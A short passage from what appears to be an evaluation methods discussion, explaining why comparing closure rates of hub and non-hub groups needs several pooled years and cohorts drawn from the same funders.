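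Comparing closure rates in and outside the hubs also requires more groups than a single year provides. If 12 of 20 non-hub groups and 8 of 20 hub groups closed, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30 points. An evaluator would have to pool several years and draw both cohorts from the same funders, so that a change in a funder's priorities affects both equally.
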